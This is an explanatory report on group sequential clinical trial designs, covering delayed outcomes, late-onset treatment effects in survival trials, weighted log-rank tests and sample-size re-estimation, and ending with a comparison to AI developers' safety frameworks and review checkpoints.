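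Many trials measure the same outcome several times before the decisive visit, so early measurements are already available. *Design and Analysis of Group Sequential Trials for Repeated Measurements* (Baayen, Blanche and colleagues, 2025) gives a tutorial on planning and analysing such trials. It adds a non-binding futility rule, shows how to compute valid p-values and confidence intervals, and supplies software in R. This removes one of the obstacles that had kept the methods from being widely used.

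### What happens to the error rates

Late measurement, if handled properly, reduces efficiency but leaves the type I error under control. The ψₖ sum to 2.5% by construction, however long the delay. Schüürhuis and colleagues show that this guarantee also holds with a non-binding futility limit.

In practice, control of the type I error is approximate, because investigators have to estimate the variance of the outcome during the trial. Hampson and Jennison simulated trials with an early and a late measurement in which neither the variances nor the correlation was known. The type I error was between 2.5% and 2.6% with a maximum of about 360 patients, and between 2.7% and 3.0% with about 90. Further simulations showed that the excess came from estimating the variances, a familiar problem in small trials with immediate outcomes too, and that not knowing the correlation made almost no difference.

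Human decisions are the greater threat. The boundaries are calculated on the assumption that the amount of late data does not depend on the results so far. A team breaks this assumption if it misses success at an interim analysis and then postpones the main analysis to collect more data. Asikanius and colleagues regard that as an unplanned change of sample size, which inflates the type I error unless the statistician corrects for it. After recruitment stops, patients may also learn the interim result, and if those on placebo switch to the drug, the pipeline data no longer compare the drug with placebo.

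The method also needs a fixed time at which each patient's outcome is complete. Survival trials have no such time, because patients who are still alive keep providing information for as long as investigators follow them. Investigators cannot realistically wait for all of it, and Hampson and Jennison largely leave these trials to the standard boundaries.

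## Effects that begin late

In a survival trial, investigators usually learn of a death soon after it happens, so an interim analysis can include nearly every outcome to date. The analysis can still mislead if the treatment has a delayed onset, meaning that its effect begins only after some time of exposure. Deaths before then provide no information about the benefit, however promptly doctors report them. Waiting for pending measurements does not solve this problem, because the trial needs outcomes from later in each patient's treatment.

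### Hazards and the log-rank test

The hazard is the rate at which patients die at a given moment, among those still alive. The hazard ratio is the hazard under the new treatment divided by the hazard in the control group. A ratio of 0.6 means treated patients are dying at 60% of the control group's rate. Standard survival methods work best under proportional hazards, where this ratio stays the same over time. When the treatment's effect is delayed, the ratio is 1 at first and falls below 1 later, so the hazards are non-proportional.

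The usual test for survival is the log-rank test. *Visualizing hypothesis tests in survival analysis under anticipated delayed effects* (2023) describes it as a sum of observed minus expected events. The analyst goes through the deaths in order of time since each patient joined. Suppose 110 control patients and 90 treated patients are alive just before a death. If the treatment makes no difference, the expected number of control deaths is 110/200, or 0.55. The analyst adds 0.45 to the total if the patient who died was in the control group and subtracts 0.55 if the patient was in the treatment group. The total divided by its standard deviation is Z, and a positive Z favours the treatment.

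When the groups are of similar size, each death adds about 1/4 to the variance of the total. With D deaths and a constant hazard ratio HR, the expected Z is therefore roughly

|ln HR| · √D / 2.

If only a share q of the deaths occur after the effect begins, the expected Z is q times as large as it would be if the effect began immediately. This is because the earlier deaths add as much random variation as the later ones but nothing to the expected difference between the groups.

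### Cancer immunotherapy

The standard case is cancer immunotherapy. Jiménez, Stalbovskaya and Jones (2018) explain in *Properties of the weighted log-rank test in the design of confirmatory studies* that these drugs generally stimulate the patient's immune cells or release a brake on them, rather than attacking the tumour directly. The cells then need time to multiply and act on the tumour, and some patients get worse before that happens. Cai and Pan (2025) report in *A Bayesian Optimal Phase II Design for Randomized Immunotherapy Trials* that in a trial of ipilimumab against melanoma, a survival benefit appeared only after about four months.

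*Nivolumab versus Docetaxel in Advanced Non-squamous Non-small Cell Lung Cancer* (Borghaei, Paz-Ares and colleagues, 2015) reports the results of CheckMate 057, which compared the immunotherapy nivolumab with the chemotherapy docetaxel in 582 patients. The interim analysis came after 413 of the 442 deaths required for the final analysis, an information fraction of 0.93. The two-sided p-value was 0.002, below the O'Brien–Fleming-type limit of 0.0408, and the monitoring committee declared nivolumab superior. The hazard ratio was 0.73, and median survival was 12.2 months on nivolumab and 9.4 months on docetaxel. The survival curves separated only after a delay, and the gap was still widening late in the trial. After a year, 51% of patients on nivolumab were alive, compared with 39% on docetaxel. After 18 months, the figures were 39% and 23%.

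The results for progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, were less clear. The median was 2.3 months on nivolumab and 4.2 on docetaxel, but after a year 19% of patients on nivolumab were free of progression, against 8% on docetaxel. Because the curves crossed, an interim analysis of progression in the first few months would have favoured docetaxel. The overall hazard ratio of 0.92, which averages nivolumab's early disadvantage with its later advantage, was not significant. *Assessment of Treatment Effects and Long-term Benefits in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Trials* cites a longer follow-up in which the ratio was still only 0.89, although an estimated 9.6% of the nivolumab group remained free of progression after four years.

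Curves can also separate late when some patients benefit and others do not, so this pattern need not mean that every patient responds late. Borghaei and colleagues suggest that subgroups may explain part of the pattern, and they found no meaningful survival difference among patients whose tumours lacked the protein PD-L1.

### A trial with 161 events

A worked example shows how much a delay can matter. Investigators plan a trial with two equal groups, a one-sided type I error of 2.5% and 90% power to detect a hazard ratio of 0.6. They need an expected Z of 3.24 at the end, so the number of events, here deaths, is

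4 × 3.24² / (ln 0.6)² ≈ 161.

At an interim analysis after 81 deaths, the trial stops for futility if Z is below 0, which means the treated group is doing worse than the control group.

The drug reduces the hazard to 0.6 of the control rate, but only after a delay. About 49 of the first 81 deaths, or 60%, come before the effect begins, so the expected Z at the interim look is 40% of the planned 2.30, or 0.92. Every patient has passed the delay by the time of the look, so all later deaths reflect the full effect. By the end of the trial, 70% of the deaths have come after the effect began, and the expected Z is 2.26.

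| | No delay | Delayed onset |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Z after 81 deaths | 2.30 | 0.92 |
| Average hazard ratio after 81 deaths | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Probability that Z is below 0 at the look | 1% | 18% |
| Probability that Z is above 2.96 at the look | 25% | 2% |
| Expected Z after 161 deaths | 3.24 | 2.26 |
| Average hazard ratio after 161 deaths | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Power of the final test | 90% | 62% |

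The power figures use a final critical value of 1.96 and do not account for the futility rule or any type I error spent on early success. The value 2.96 is the O'Brien–Fleming-type limit for an interim analysis at the halfway point.

The delay lowers the expected B-value by 0.98 at both the interim look and the final analysis. The loss is more serious at the interim look because less evidence has accumulated by then. The expected path is flat at first and then rises at the planned rate, so a forecast that extends the early results in a straight line will be too pessimistic.

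Of every 100 trials, the futility rule wrongly stops 18. About 3 of those would have succeeded if they had continued, so following the rule lowers power from 62% to about 59%. The other 15 would have failed anyway, because 161 deaths are too few to reliably detect an effect that starts late. Removing the rule would therefore do little for this trial, whose main defect is its small size.

### Why false positives do not become more common

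The type I error is calculated on the assumption that the treatment has no effect at any time, so there is no effect to be delayed. At every death, the probability that the patient belonged to the control group equals that group's share of the patients still alive. The expected total is therefore zero at every look, and the boundaries' error rates do not change. Jiménez and colleagues ran 200,000 simulated trials for a range of delays, and the log-rank test's type I error stayed at 2.5%.

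Futility stops do not raise the type I error either. In the 161-event trial, stopping when Z is below 0 reduces it from 2.50% to 2.47%. In a test for benefit, delayed onset thus makes effective treatments harder to detect without making ineffective ones more likely to pass. If the test is meant to detect a delayed harm, the same loss of power means that more harmful treatments go undetected.

### More deaths or longer follow-up

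The simplest remedy is to plan for the delay. If a share q of the deaths come after the effect begins, the required number of deaths is the original number divided by q². With q at 0.70, the 161-event trial needs about 331 deaths, and about twice as many patients to finish in the same time.

Longer follow-up is more efficient in principle, because every additional death among patients already in the trial comes after the effect begins. About 249 deaths would be enough. But if the trial has 268 patients and 60% have died by the planned end, the investigators would have to wait until 93% had died. They would probably enroll more patients and wait moderately longer instead.

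Neither change makes the old futility rule safe. If the investigators enlarge the trial to 331 deaths but still stop when Z is below 0 halfway, the rule wrongly stops 9% of trials. About half of these would have succeeded, so power falls from 90% to 85%. Futility stopping does more damage in a trial of adequate size than in the original one, because more of the stopped trials would have succeeded.

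### Futility rules that wait

A common rule in cancer trials, proposed by Wieand, Schroeder and O'Fallon in 1994, is to stop if the treated group is doing worse at half the planned deaths. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* notes that this reduces power only a little because the data are checked only once. The same review describes a rule by Freidlin and colleagues that starts earlier, once a negative result would exclude the planned effect. For a trial with 90% power, that point is at an information fraction of (1.96/3.24)², or 0.37, which is 59 deaths in the 161-event trial. If 49 of those deaths occur before the drug takes effect, the rule stops more than a third of trials of an effective drug. A negative result at that point excludes a constant hazard ratio of 0.6 but not one that reaches 0.6 later.

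Some companies have responded by abandoning futility monitoring, according to *Adaptive Design with Bayesian Informed Interim Decisions*. Jiménez and colleagues also advise against futility looks when a delay is likely. But without futility monitoring, patients continue to receive drugs that do not work. The rule of stopping when Z is below 0 ends half of all trials of an ineffective drug at the first look.

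In 2018, Korn and Freidlin proposed keeping futility monitoring but delaying it. According to *NPH Futility*, a guide to trial design software, their rule allows a futility analysis only when at least half the planned deaths have occurred and at least two thirds of the deaths so far came more than three months after the patient joined the trial.

The guide applies several rules to a trial with 680 patients who join over 12 months. The hazard ratio is 1 for the first three months and 0.693 afterwards, and the trial ends after 512 deaths. The average hazard ratio is 0.81 at the first interim look, after 256 deaths, 0.77 at the second, after 384, and 0.75 at the end. Stopping at either interim look if the treated group is doing worse lowers power from 90.5% to 88.4%, and nearly all the wrongful stops happen at the first look. Waiting as Korn and Freidlin propose would move the first look from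 about month 15 to about month 20. Recruitment is over by month 12, so stopping at either date would not reduce enrollment, but if the treatment doesn't work, stopping at the earlier date would spare patients some months of it.

Another option is to divide a small permitted loss of power among the looks, as error spending divides the type I error. If the designer includes the delay in this calculation, the limits are lenient early and strict later. In the 512-death trial, one such rule has 90.3% power and stops after 256 deaths only if the estimated hazard ratio is above 1.18, and after 384 deaths only if it is above 0.98. These limits imply that an ineffective drug has about a 10% chance of stopping at the first look and a 58% chance by the second, compared with 50% and 60% under the simpler rule. (The guide gives probabilities below 1% for an ineffective drug, which are too low for these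 limits.) The lenient rule thus avoids almost all of the lost power and still stops most trials of ineffective drugs, though usually later.

Waiting works best when deaths before the effect's onset are a small part of the total. They make up about a fifth of the 512 deaths in the guide's example. In the 161-event trial they make up 30%, and two thirds of the deaths would come after onset only once 146 patients had died. An interim analysis at that point would wrongly stop 2% of trials instead of 18%, but stopping would save little because the trial would need only 15 more deaths to finish.

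### Giving late deaths more weight

A designer can also change the test. A weighted log-rank test multiplies each difference between observed and expected deaths by a weight before adding it to the total. In the Fleming–Harrington family the weight is

S^ρ (1 − S)^γ,

where S is the estimated share of all patients still alive at that moment, and the designer chooses ρ and γ in advance. Setting both to 0 gives the ordinary log-rank test. With ρ = 0 and γ = 1, the weight starts at 0 and rises as patients die, so late deaths count most.

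Jiménez and colleagues calculated how many deaths each test needs for 90% power when median survival in the control group is six months and the hazard ratio is 0.667 after the effect begins.

| Delay before onset | Deaths needed, log-rank test | Deaths needed, late weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 258 | 369 |
| 1 month | 359 | 376 |
| 2 months | 492 | 406 |
| 3 months | 686 | 468 |
| 4 months | 986 | 578 |
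| 5 months | 1,436 | 741 |

Late weights are worth using once the delay reaches about two months. If there is no delay, a trial that uses them must observe 43% more deaths. They also raised the type I error slightly in the simulations, probably because they rely on data from the end of the trial, when few patients remain and the normal approximation is less accurate. Jiménez and colleagues correct for this by testing at a slightly stricter level.

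A more serious problem is that a positive result may not mean the drug improves survival. *Modestly Weighted Logrank Tests* (Magirr and Burman, 2018) distinguishes the weak null hypothesis, that survival is the same in both groups at all times, from the strong null hypothesis, that survival with the new drug is never better and may be worse. A late-weighted test can control the type I error rate under the weak null and still often favour a drug for which the strong null is true.

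In one example, a drug raises the death rate from 4.6% to 7.7% a month for six months and lowers it to 4.0% afterwards. After six months, 63% of treated patients are alive, compared with 76% of the control group. The treated group catches up only at about month 36, when the trial ends. A test that gives no weight to deaths in the first six months compares only the survivors, among whom treated patients die more slowly. In the simulations, this test found the drug better much more often than the nominal 2.5% of the time, although the drug never gave patients a meaningfully better chance of being alive at any point in the trial.

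Magirr and Burman trace the problem to the score that a test implicitly gives each patient. A reasonable test should never score an earlier death as a better outcome than a later one. But a test that gives no weight to deaths before month six counts a death in month two less heavily against the drug than a death in month seven. The Fleming–Harrington weights with ρ = 0 and γ = 1 have the same defect, because each death counts more heavily against the drug than the one before it until half the patients have died.

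The proposed solution is to keep the score constant up to a chosen time t\*, then let it decline as in the ordinary test. In a later form, which *Non-proportional hazards in immuno-oncology* (2020) gives, the corresponding weight is

1 / max{S(t), S(t\*)}.

The weight starts at 1, rises as patients die, and stays constant after t\*. If half the patients are alive at t\*, the largest weight is twice the smallest, which is why Magirr and Burman call the weights modest. These weights give all deaths before t\* the same score, and no early death counts as a good outcome. The probability of favouring a drug that is never better therefore stays below the permitted level.

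When hazards are proportional, a modestly weighted test loses little power compared with the log-rank test. In simulations with t\* at 18 months, it had 75% power and the log-rank test had 77%. When the effect began after six months, the modest test had 80% power and the log-rank test had 70%, and the log-rank test would have needed about 27% more data to match it. *Design and Analysis of group-sequential clinical trials* (2021) adds that the modest test has independent increments, so designers can use it with the usual boundaries. The gain is small in trials where few patients die, because S stays close to 1 and the weights hardly vary.

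### How the tests compare

Designers who do not know whether the effect will be delayed can use MaxCombo, which computes several weighted statistics and takes the largest. This is another case of multiple testing on overlapping data, so the critical value must be higher. For the log-rank test combined with the late-weighted test, the correlation is about 0.87 and the one-sided critical value is about 2.13.

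The next table gives approximate power for the 161-event trial, assuming its 268 patients join at about the same time. The modest weights become constant once half the patients have died.

| Test | Power, no delay | Power, delayed onset | Controls the error if the drug is never better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 90% | 62% | Yes |
| Deaths before onset ignored | 77% | 77% | No |
| Fleming–Harrington late weights | 80% | 72% | No |
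| Larger of log-rank and late-weighted | 88% | 70% | No |
| Modest weights | 88% | 69% | Yes |

Ignoring deaths before onset gives the highest power under delay, but it requires the designer to know when the effect begins. The combined test (MaxCombo) and the modest test perform almost equally well. The modest test seems preferable, since MaxCombo can still favour a harmful drug through its late-weighted component. None of the tests restores 90% power, so a trial with an expected delay still needs more deaths.

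Restricted mean survival time does not use hazards. It is the average time that patients survive up to a fixed cutoff, which equals the area under the survival curve to that point. A drug that never improves survival cannot produce a larger area than the control, so this comparison also controls the error under the strong hypothesis. A late effect adds little area unless the cutoff is well after onset, and Magirr and Burman consider the choice of cutoff somewhat arbitrary. They also tested landmark analysis, which compares the shares of patients alive at one date. At its best date, it was 14% more efficient than the log-rank test under delay and 13% less efficient under proportional hazards. The modest test did better than landmark analysis in both cases.

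Even a test that rejects the strong hypothesis shows only that survival is better at some time. Doctors still need the full survival curves to see whether that benefit comes with a higher early risk.

### Modelling the onset

A third approach is to include the delay in the statistical model. Cai and Pan do this for small immunotherapy trials, treating the time of onset as uncertain within a range supplied by experts. In their model, both groups have the same hazard before onset. Early outcomes in the treated group are therefore used to estimate the control hazard and no longer dilute the estimate of the later effect.

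Cai and Pan compared this design with an existing Bayesian design that assumes proportional hazards. Both have up to 40 patients in each group, one futility look and a permitted type I error of 10%. In every row below, the drug halves the hazard once its effect begins.

| Onset | Design | Type I error | Effective drug wrongly stopped early | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Standard | 9.7% | 5.2% | 91.0% |
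| Immediate | Delay modelled | 7.7% | 4.4% | 90.0% |
| 1 month | Standard | 8.5% | 26.8% | 55.9% |
| 1 month | Delay modelled | 7.8% | 5.6% | 87.7% |
| 2.25 months | Standard | 9.8% | 48.1% | 41.9% |
| 2.25 months | Delay modelled | 8.0% | 7.7% | 82.5% |

As in the 161-event trial, the standard design's type I error stays steady but its power falls sharply. The new design prevents most of that loss. When Cai and Pan moved the true onset from 2.0 to 2.5 months in a plan based on an actual lung cancer trial, power fell from 88.0% to 85.5%, while the type I error stayed between 8.4% and 8.9%. Doubling recruitment from 6 to 12 patients per group per month reduced power by about six percentage points, because patients had spent less time in the trial after onset at the time of analysis.

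*FLEX-CP-DT* (2026) models how count outcomes change over time and uses that pattern to forecast whether a trial will succeed. In simulations where the drug always reduced risk by 25% at the final analysis, the method wrongly declared futility less often than four alternatives that assume a constant rate when the drug's effect was delayed. Without a delay, it performed about as well as the standard approach.

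These gains depend on the model being right about the early period. Cai and Pan assume that the drug has no effect before onset, which excludes early harm. If the drug did cause early deaths, the model would use them to estimate the control group's hazard, making the existing treatment look worse and the new one better. Their type I error rates apply to a drug that never has an effect, and the design doesn't guarantee protection against a drug that harms patients first.

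## Changing the sample size at an interim look

A trial planned for 161 deaths is too small if the drug's effect begins late, but investigators may not suspect this until the trial is under way. They might then want to enlarge the trial rather than let it fail. Changing the planned sample size based on interim data is called sample-size re-estimation. Its effect on the type I error depends on which data the investigators use and how they test the result afterwards.

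### Blinded and unblinded re-estimation

For a comparison of two averages with a one-sided error of 2.5% and 90% power, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² · 2σ² / δ²

patients, where δ is the treatment effect and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Investigators have to guess both. If δ is 4 and they expect σ to be 10, they need 132 patients per group. If σ turns out to be 12, they need 190, and a trial with 132 has only 77% power.

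Blinded re-estimation corrects the guess about σ without revealing who received which treatment. The statistician calculates the standard deviation of all patients' outcomes together. A real treatment effect inflates this figure a little, from 10 to 10.2 in the example, because the two groups have different averages. Jennison cites work by Friede and Miller showing that, for normally distributed outcomes, blinded re-estimation leaves the type I error almost unchanged. In a non-inferiority trial, however, which tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an old one, the ordinary test can have too high an error rate after a blinded change in sample size.

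In a survival trial, a blinded review can show that patients are dying more slowly than expected and that the trial therefore needs more patients to reach 161 deaths on time. But it cannot show that 161 is the wrong number, because a fall in the pooled death rate after a few months could mean either that the treatment has begun to work or that the frailest patients died first.

Unblinded re-estimation uses the interim estimate of the treatment effect. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the council in which drug regulators and industry agree on common standards, recommends that an independent committee do the re-estimation. Someone who knows the rule may still be able to work back from the new sample size to the estimate, so ICH suggests rules with only a few possible sizes.

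The guideline is not known to be final, so the 2025 text is best treated as a draft. ICH endorsed it for consultation in June 2025, and the notice of the American version, FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), marks it "Not for implementation". *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies objected to having to justify an adaptive design more fully than a conventional one. The council adopted an annex on good clinical practice in June 2026, but Eglovitch's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (2026) does not list E20 among the guidelines adopted or moving forward. The next assembly was due in November, and RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports that the adoption of a stability testing guideline was announced that month, but no announcement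 about E20 is known.

### How an uncorrected change inflates the error

ICH warns that the type I error can more than double if investigators choose the sample size from the interim effect and then use the ordinary test. Michael Proschan and Sally Hunsberger worked out the worst case in 1995. Suppose n₁ patients have outcomes at the interim look and the test statistic is z. The investigators choose any total N, then test all the data against 1.96. If the treatment has no effect, the probability of a false positive from this point is

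1 − Φ((1.96 − z√(n₁/N)) / √(1 − n₁/N)).

For z between 0 and 1.96, this probability is highest at N = n₁(1.96/z)². That is the size at which the trial would finish exactly on 1.96 if the present estimate held. If z is already above 1.96, the worst choice is to stop at once and declare success. If z is negative, it is to recruit so many new patients that the bad start no longer matters. Averaging over all values of z gives a type I error of

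α + ¼ exp(−1.96²/2) = 2.5% + 3.7% = 6.2%.

Few sponsors have that much freedom. The table gives the highest error rate that investigators could produce, deliberately or not, under tighter limits when the interim look is at the halfway point.

| What the investigators may do after the look | Highest possible type I error |
|---|---|
| Keep the planned size | 2.5% |
| Enlarge the trial to at most twice its planned size | 3.1% |
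| Enlarge it without limit | 4.3% |
| Choose any size, or stop at once | 6.2% |

A capped increase in sample size therefore doesn't produce the doubling that ICH mentions on its own. Much of the doubling comes from stopping early without a corrected boundary, which is the older problem of repeated looks.

### Tests that allow the size to change

Peter Bauer and Karl Köhne proposed a general solution in 1994. The analyst tests the data from each stage separately and obtains two p-values, P₁ from the patients before the look and P₂ from those after it. If the treatment has no effect, each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and P₂ has this property whatever size the investigators chose for the second stage. The quantity −2 ln(P₁P₂) then follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, so the test rejects the null hypothesis when

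P₁P₂ ≤ exp(−½χ²₄,₁₋α) = 0.0038.

The test can give a significant result when the p-value from each stage is 0.06. It weights the two stages equally, even if one has far more patients. It also differs from the ordinary test even when the sample size stays as planned.

Lu Cui, James Hung and Sue-Jane Wang removed that second drawback in 1999. Let t be the information fraction at the look under the original plan, and let Z₂ be the statistic from the second-stage data alone. Their statistic is

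Z = √t · Z₁ + √(1 − t) · Z₂,

and the critical value remains 1.96. The squared weights add up to 1, so Z follows the standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis. If the size stays as planned, Z is the ordinary test statistic. If it changes, the weights must stay as they were. Jennison presents this as a case of the inverse normal combination test, the same kind of weighted sum that Hall and Ding used for late data. ICH generally recommends methods of this kind because they remain valid when the committee departs from the planned rule for changing the size.

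Fixed weights count patients unequally and lose some information when the sample size changes. Suppose a trial planned for 100 patients in each stage enlarges the second stage to 300. The second stage still has the same weight as the first, so each later patient counts only 58% as much as an early one. If the effect is constant, the trial loses about 7% of its information. Critics object more to the unequal treatment of patients than to this small loss.

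Proschan and Hunsberger's 1995 paper also introduced the conditional error function. It is the probability, calculated as if the treatment had no effect, that the original plan would end in rejection given the interim result:

A(z) = 1 − Φ((1.96 − √t · z) / √(1 − t)).

Averaged over all interim results, A(z) is 2.5%, so investigators can replace the rest of the trial with any new design whose type I error is at most A(z). At the halfway point, an interim Z of 1.5 allows a type I error of 10% in the second stage, and an interim Z of 0 allows 0.3%. If the original plan had a single final test, this method gives the same result as the Cui–Hung–Wang statistic. In 2001, Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer extended the principle to trials with several looks and to changes not planned in the protocol.

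These tests don't make the estimated effect reliable. ICH notes that conventional estimates and confidence intervals may be wrong after such a change. A larger trial can also reach significance with a smaller observed effect. In an ordinary test, doubling the sample lowers the smallest observed effect that reaches significance by 29%, so sponsors need to decide beforehand whether an effect of that size would matter to patients.

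### The promising zone

In 2011, Cyrus Mehta and Stuart Pocock proposed a popular rule for choosing the new sample size. It uses conditional power, the probability that the trial will succeed given the interim data and an assumed effect for the rest of the trial. They assume the effect seen so far will continue.

Their main example is a schizophrenia trial in which patients' symptoms are measured after 26 weeks. The plan is for 442 patients, which gives 61% power if the drug improves the symptom score by 1.6 points. The sponsor would like 80%. At the interim look, 208 patients have outcomes and another 208 are in the pipeline. The rule is:

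- If conditional power is 80% or more, the result is favourable and the trial keeps its 442 patients.
- If it is between 36.5% and 80%, the result is promising. The trial grows until conditional power reaches 80%, up to a limit of 884 patients.
- If it is below 36.5%, the result is unfavourable and the size again stays at 442.

The final analysis uses the ordinary test, which is justified by a 2004 result from Chen, DeMets and Lan. The worst-case formula above helps to explain why. The probability of a false positive peaks at the sample size where conditional power on the current trend is 50%. If conditional power is above 50%, the planned trial is already larger than that size, and enlarging it further makes a false positive less likely. Gao, Ware and Mehta later showed that the lower limit on conditional power can be less than 50%. Between that limit and 50%, a large enough increase takes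 the trial past the peak, to a size where a false positive is no more likely than under the original plan.

Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull objected that the rule has very little benefit. Jennison reports that it raises power from 61% to 66% in the schizophrenia trial. A trial with a fixed size of 490 has the same power and needs fewer patients than the promising-zone design uses on average when the true effect is between 1 and 2 points. A group sequential design also matches the power. It stops at the first look if Z is at least 2.54 or at most 0.12, and otherwise continues to 514 patients. It uses fewer patients on average than the promising-zone design for every true effect, even counting pipeline patients whose results it does not use.

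One reason is that the rule uses the interim estimate both as the evidence so far and as the forecast of later results, so a slightly lucky or unlucky start changes the sample size a lot. Jennison and Turnbull's own rule assumes a fixed effect of 1.6 points and adds patients only while the gain in conditional power is enough to justify enlarging the trial. It makes smaller increases over a wider range of interim results and combines the stages with fixed weights.

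Mehta and Pocock had answered earlier criticism by calling such results "of limited practical value" to industry sponsors. They argued that a company may be unable to commit to a large trial at the start but willing to pay for one after seeing promising data. Jennison replies that both kinds of design need a commitment to the maximum size if it is needed. Jennison is right about the statistics, since the stated power assumes that the money will be available. A sponsor who can raise funds only after a good interim result still has a financial reason to use re-estimation, though not an efficiency reason. The two sides have since moved closer. In 2019 Hsiao, Liu and Mehta called Jennison and Turnbull's proposals the "gold standard" and developed variations on them.

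### Conditional power when the effect begins late

The dispute assumes that the effect is the same before and after the look. With delayed onset it is not, and a forecast from the current trend can be badly wrong. In terms of the B-value, conditional power is

CP(θ) = 1 − Φ((1.96 − B(t) − θ(1 − t)) / √(1 − t)),

where θ is the expected final Z of a trial that had the assumed effect throughout. In the 161-event trial with delayed onset, the expected Z after 81 deaths is 0.92, which makes B(t) 0.65. The next table shows what a committee would calculate from exactly this result. The last column is based on fixed weights.

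| Assumed hazard ratio for later deaths | Conditional power with the planned 80 further deaths | Further deaths needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 3% | – |
| 0.82 (current trend) | 17% | 696 |
| 0.60 (the true later effect) | 67% | 112 |

The trial is more likely than not to succeed, and 32 deaths beyond the planned number would raise its chance of success to 80%, provided that all of them come after the effect begins. Projecting from the current trend would wrongly suggest that the trial is close to hopeless and too expensive to rescue.

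A committee that stopped whenever conditional power on the current trend was below 20% would end this trial. It would end 52% of trials with this delay, compared with 9% if the drug worked from the start. The earlier rule of stopping when Z is below 0 ended 18%.

The promising zone lets the trial continue but adds little power. With Mehta and Pocock's limits and a maximum of 322 deaths, the trial grows only if Z is between 1.22 and 1.81. Because of the delay, 62% of trials fall below that range and only 20% fall in it. Power rises from 62% to about 64%, and the average number of deaths rises to 180. A trial planned for 180 deaths from the start would have 70% power. The 64% and 70% figures are both generous, because they assume that every added death comes after the effect begins.

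Jiménez and colleagues nevertheless see re-estimation as a way to recover power when investigators have misjudged the delay. This works only if the forecast allows for a late effect. The committee could assume the protocol's planned hazard ratio of 0.60, which in this example happens to be the true later value. But the interim data offer little support for that assumption, because a Z of 0.92 is only about 1.5 times as likely with this delayed effect as with no effect. If the drug is useless, a committee that assumes 0.60 will spend more money and expose more patients to it. Investigators therefore have to base the assumption on what is known about how the drug works, and they should record it before the look. With fixed weights, a wrong assumption affects power and cost but not the type I error rate.

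### When early information reaches the later stage

To control the type I error, all these tests also require that, if the treatment has no effect, the second-stage statistic is independent of everything that influenced the new design. This is automatic when outcomes are immediate, because the second stage consists of new patients. In a survival trial, patients who are alive at the look belong to both stages, because their survival so far counts in the first and their later deaths count in the second.

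That overlap does no harm if the decision depends only on the log-rank statistic, whose later increments are independent of its earlier ones. Peter Bauer and Martin Posch pointed out in 2004 that the guarantee fails when investigators also use other information about the surviving patients. A patient whose scan shows tumour growth, for example, will probably die sooner. Investigators who know that tumours have grown more often in the control group can predict part of the second-stage result, and may choose the sample size accordingly.

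In an extreme example, a trial of a useless drug has outcomes from 100 patients and is waiting for outcomes from the other 100 in its planned sample. An early measurement predicts the pending outcomes perfectly. If they will make the final result significant, the investigators keep the planned size. Otherwise they recruit another 200 patients. The type I error is 3.9%, even though they use the Cui–Hung–Wang statistic with the correct weights, because they have in effect looked at the result twice. With imperfect prediction the error is lower, but still above 2.5%.

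Hiding all such information from whoever chooses the sample size would be safest, but it conflicts with the committee's other duties. ICH says that the committee should generally have access to unblinded efficacy and safety data, and a committee that protects patients can hardly ignore tumour growth or side effects. Statisticians have therefore looked for tests that remain valid when the committee has seen all of this information.

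In 2011, Martin Jenkins, Andrew Stone and Christopher Jennison published a design that divides the trial by patient instead of by date. Patients who joined before the interim look belong to the first stage, and their deaths count towards that stage even if they occur after the look. Patients who joined afterwards belong to the second stage. The p-values from the two stages are then independent, whatever the committee knew. But the investigators must fix the length of the first group's follow-up in advance, and if they prolong the trial, later deaths in that group do not count in the test. Jiménez and colleagues, who use a test of this type, note that it rules out early stopping for efficacy, because the first-stage p-value is not available until the end.

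A year later, Sebastian Irle and Helmut Schäfer reached a similar result through the conditional error principle. In their method, investigators follow the patients who joined before the interim look until the originally planned end of the trial. Deaths among these patients after that point again do not affect the trial's result. The log-rank statistic from this group determines how much type I error remains for the new part of the trial. Investigators can examine the data at any time, and can use the method even if the protocol did not mention adaptation.

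Dominic Magirr, Thomas Jaki, Franz Koenig and Martin Posch showed in 2016 that the discarded deaths can be a substantial part of the data. They constructed a test that includes every death. To control the type I error, they had to assume that the investigators picked the most misleading time to end the first group's follow-up. This assumption raises the critical value, so the trial loses power even when the investigators did not pick the time that way.

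Discarding late deaths is especially wasteful when a treatment takes time to work. In the 161-event trial, the extra 32 deaths would come from following the original patients for longer, but both earlier methods would exclude them. The investigators would have to recruit new patients instead, and some of those would die before the drug could help them. They can avoid much of this loss by planning a long follow-up for the first patients at the outset, because the methods exclude only deaths after the date fixed in advance.

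## How AI developers stage decisions to train and release models

A clinical trial's protocol sets out, before the first patient joins, when investigators will examine the data and what results would make them stop the trial. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is its safety framework, a published policy on when the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and how it will act on the results. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them.

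Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and the company's board can change it. The policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, and the ninth, version 3.4, was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Over these versions, Anthropic replaced most of its fixed tests and intervals with periodic judgements about overall risk.

### The checkpoints a model passes

A checkpoint is a point in training or deployment when people review evidence and decide whether to proceed. (Engineers also use the word for a saved copy of a partly trained model, which Anthropic calls a snapshot.) The table combines Anthropic's rules with its recent practice.

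| Checkpoint | What triggers it | Evidence | Who decides | What a later "no" can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Until February 2026, a set rise in capability or six months of improvements | Tests on snapshots | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Training can pause, and the company can delete the model |
| Before internal use | A new model is ready to work on company systems | About a dozen quick checks | Research leadership | Staff lose access, but the model's past actions remain |
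| Before release | A release candidate is ready | Internal and outside tests, published in a system card | Responsible Scaling Officer, on the risk assessment | The company can delay or narrow the release |
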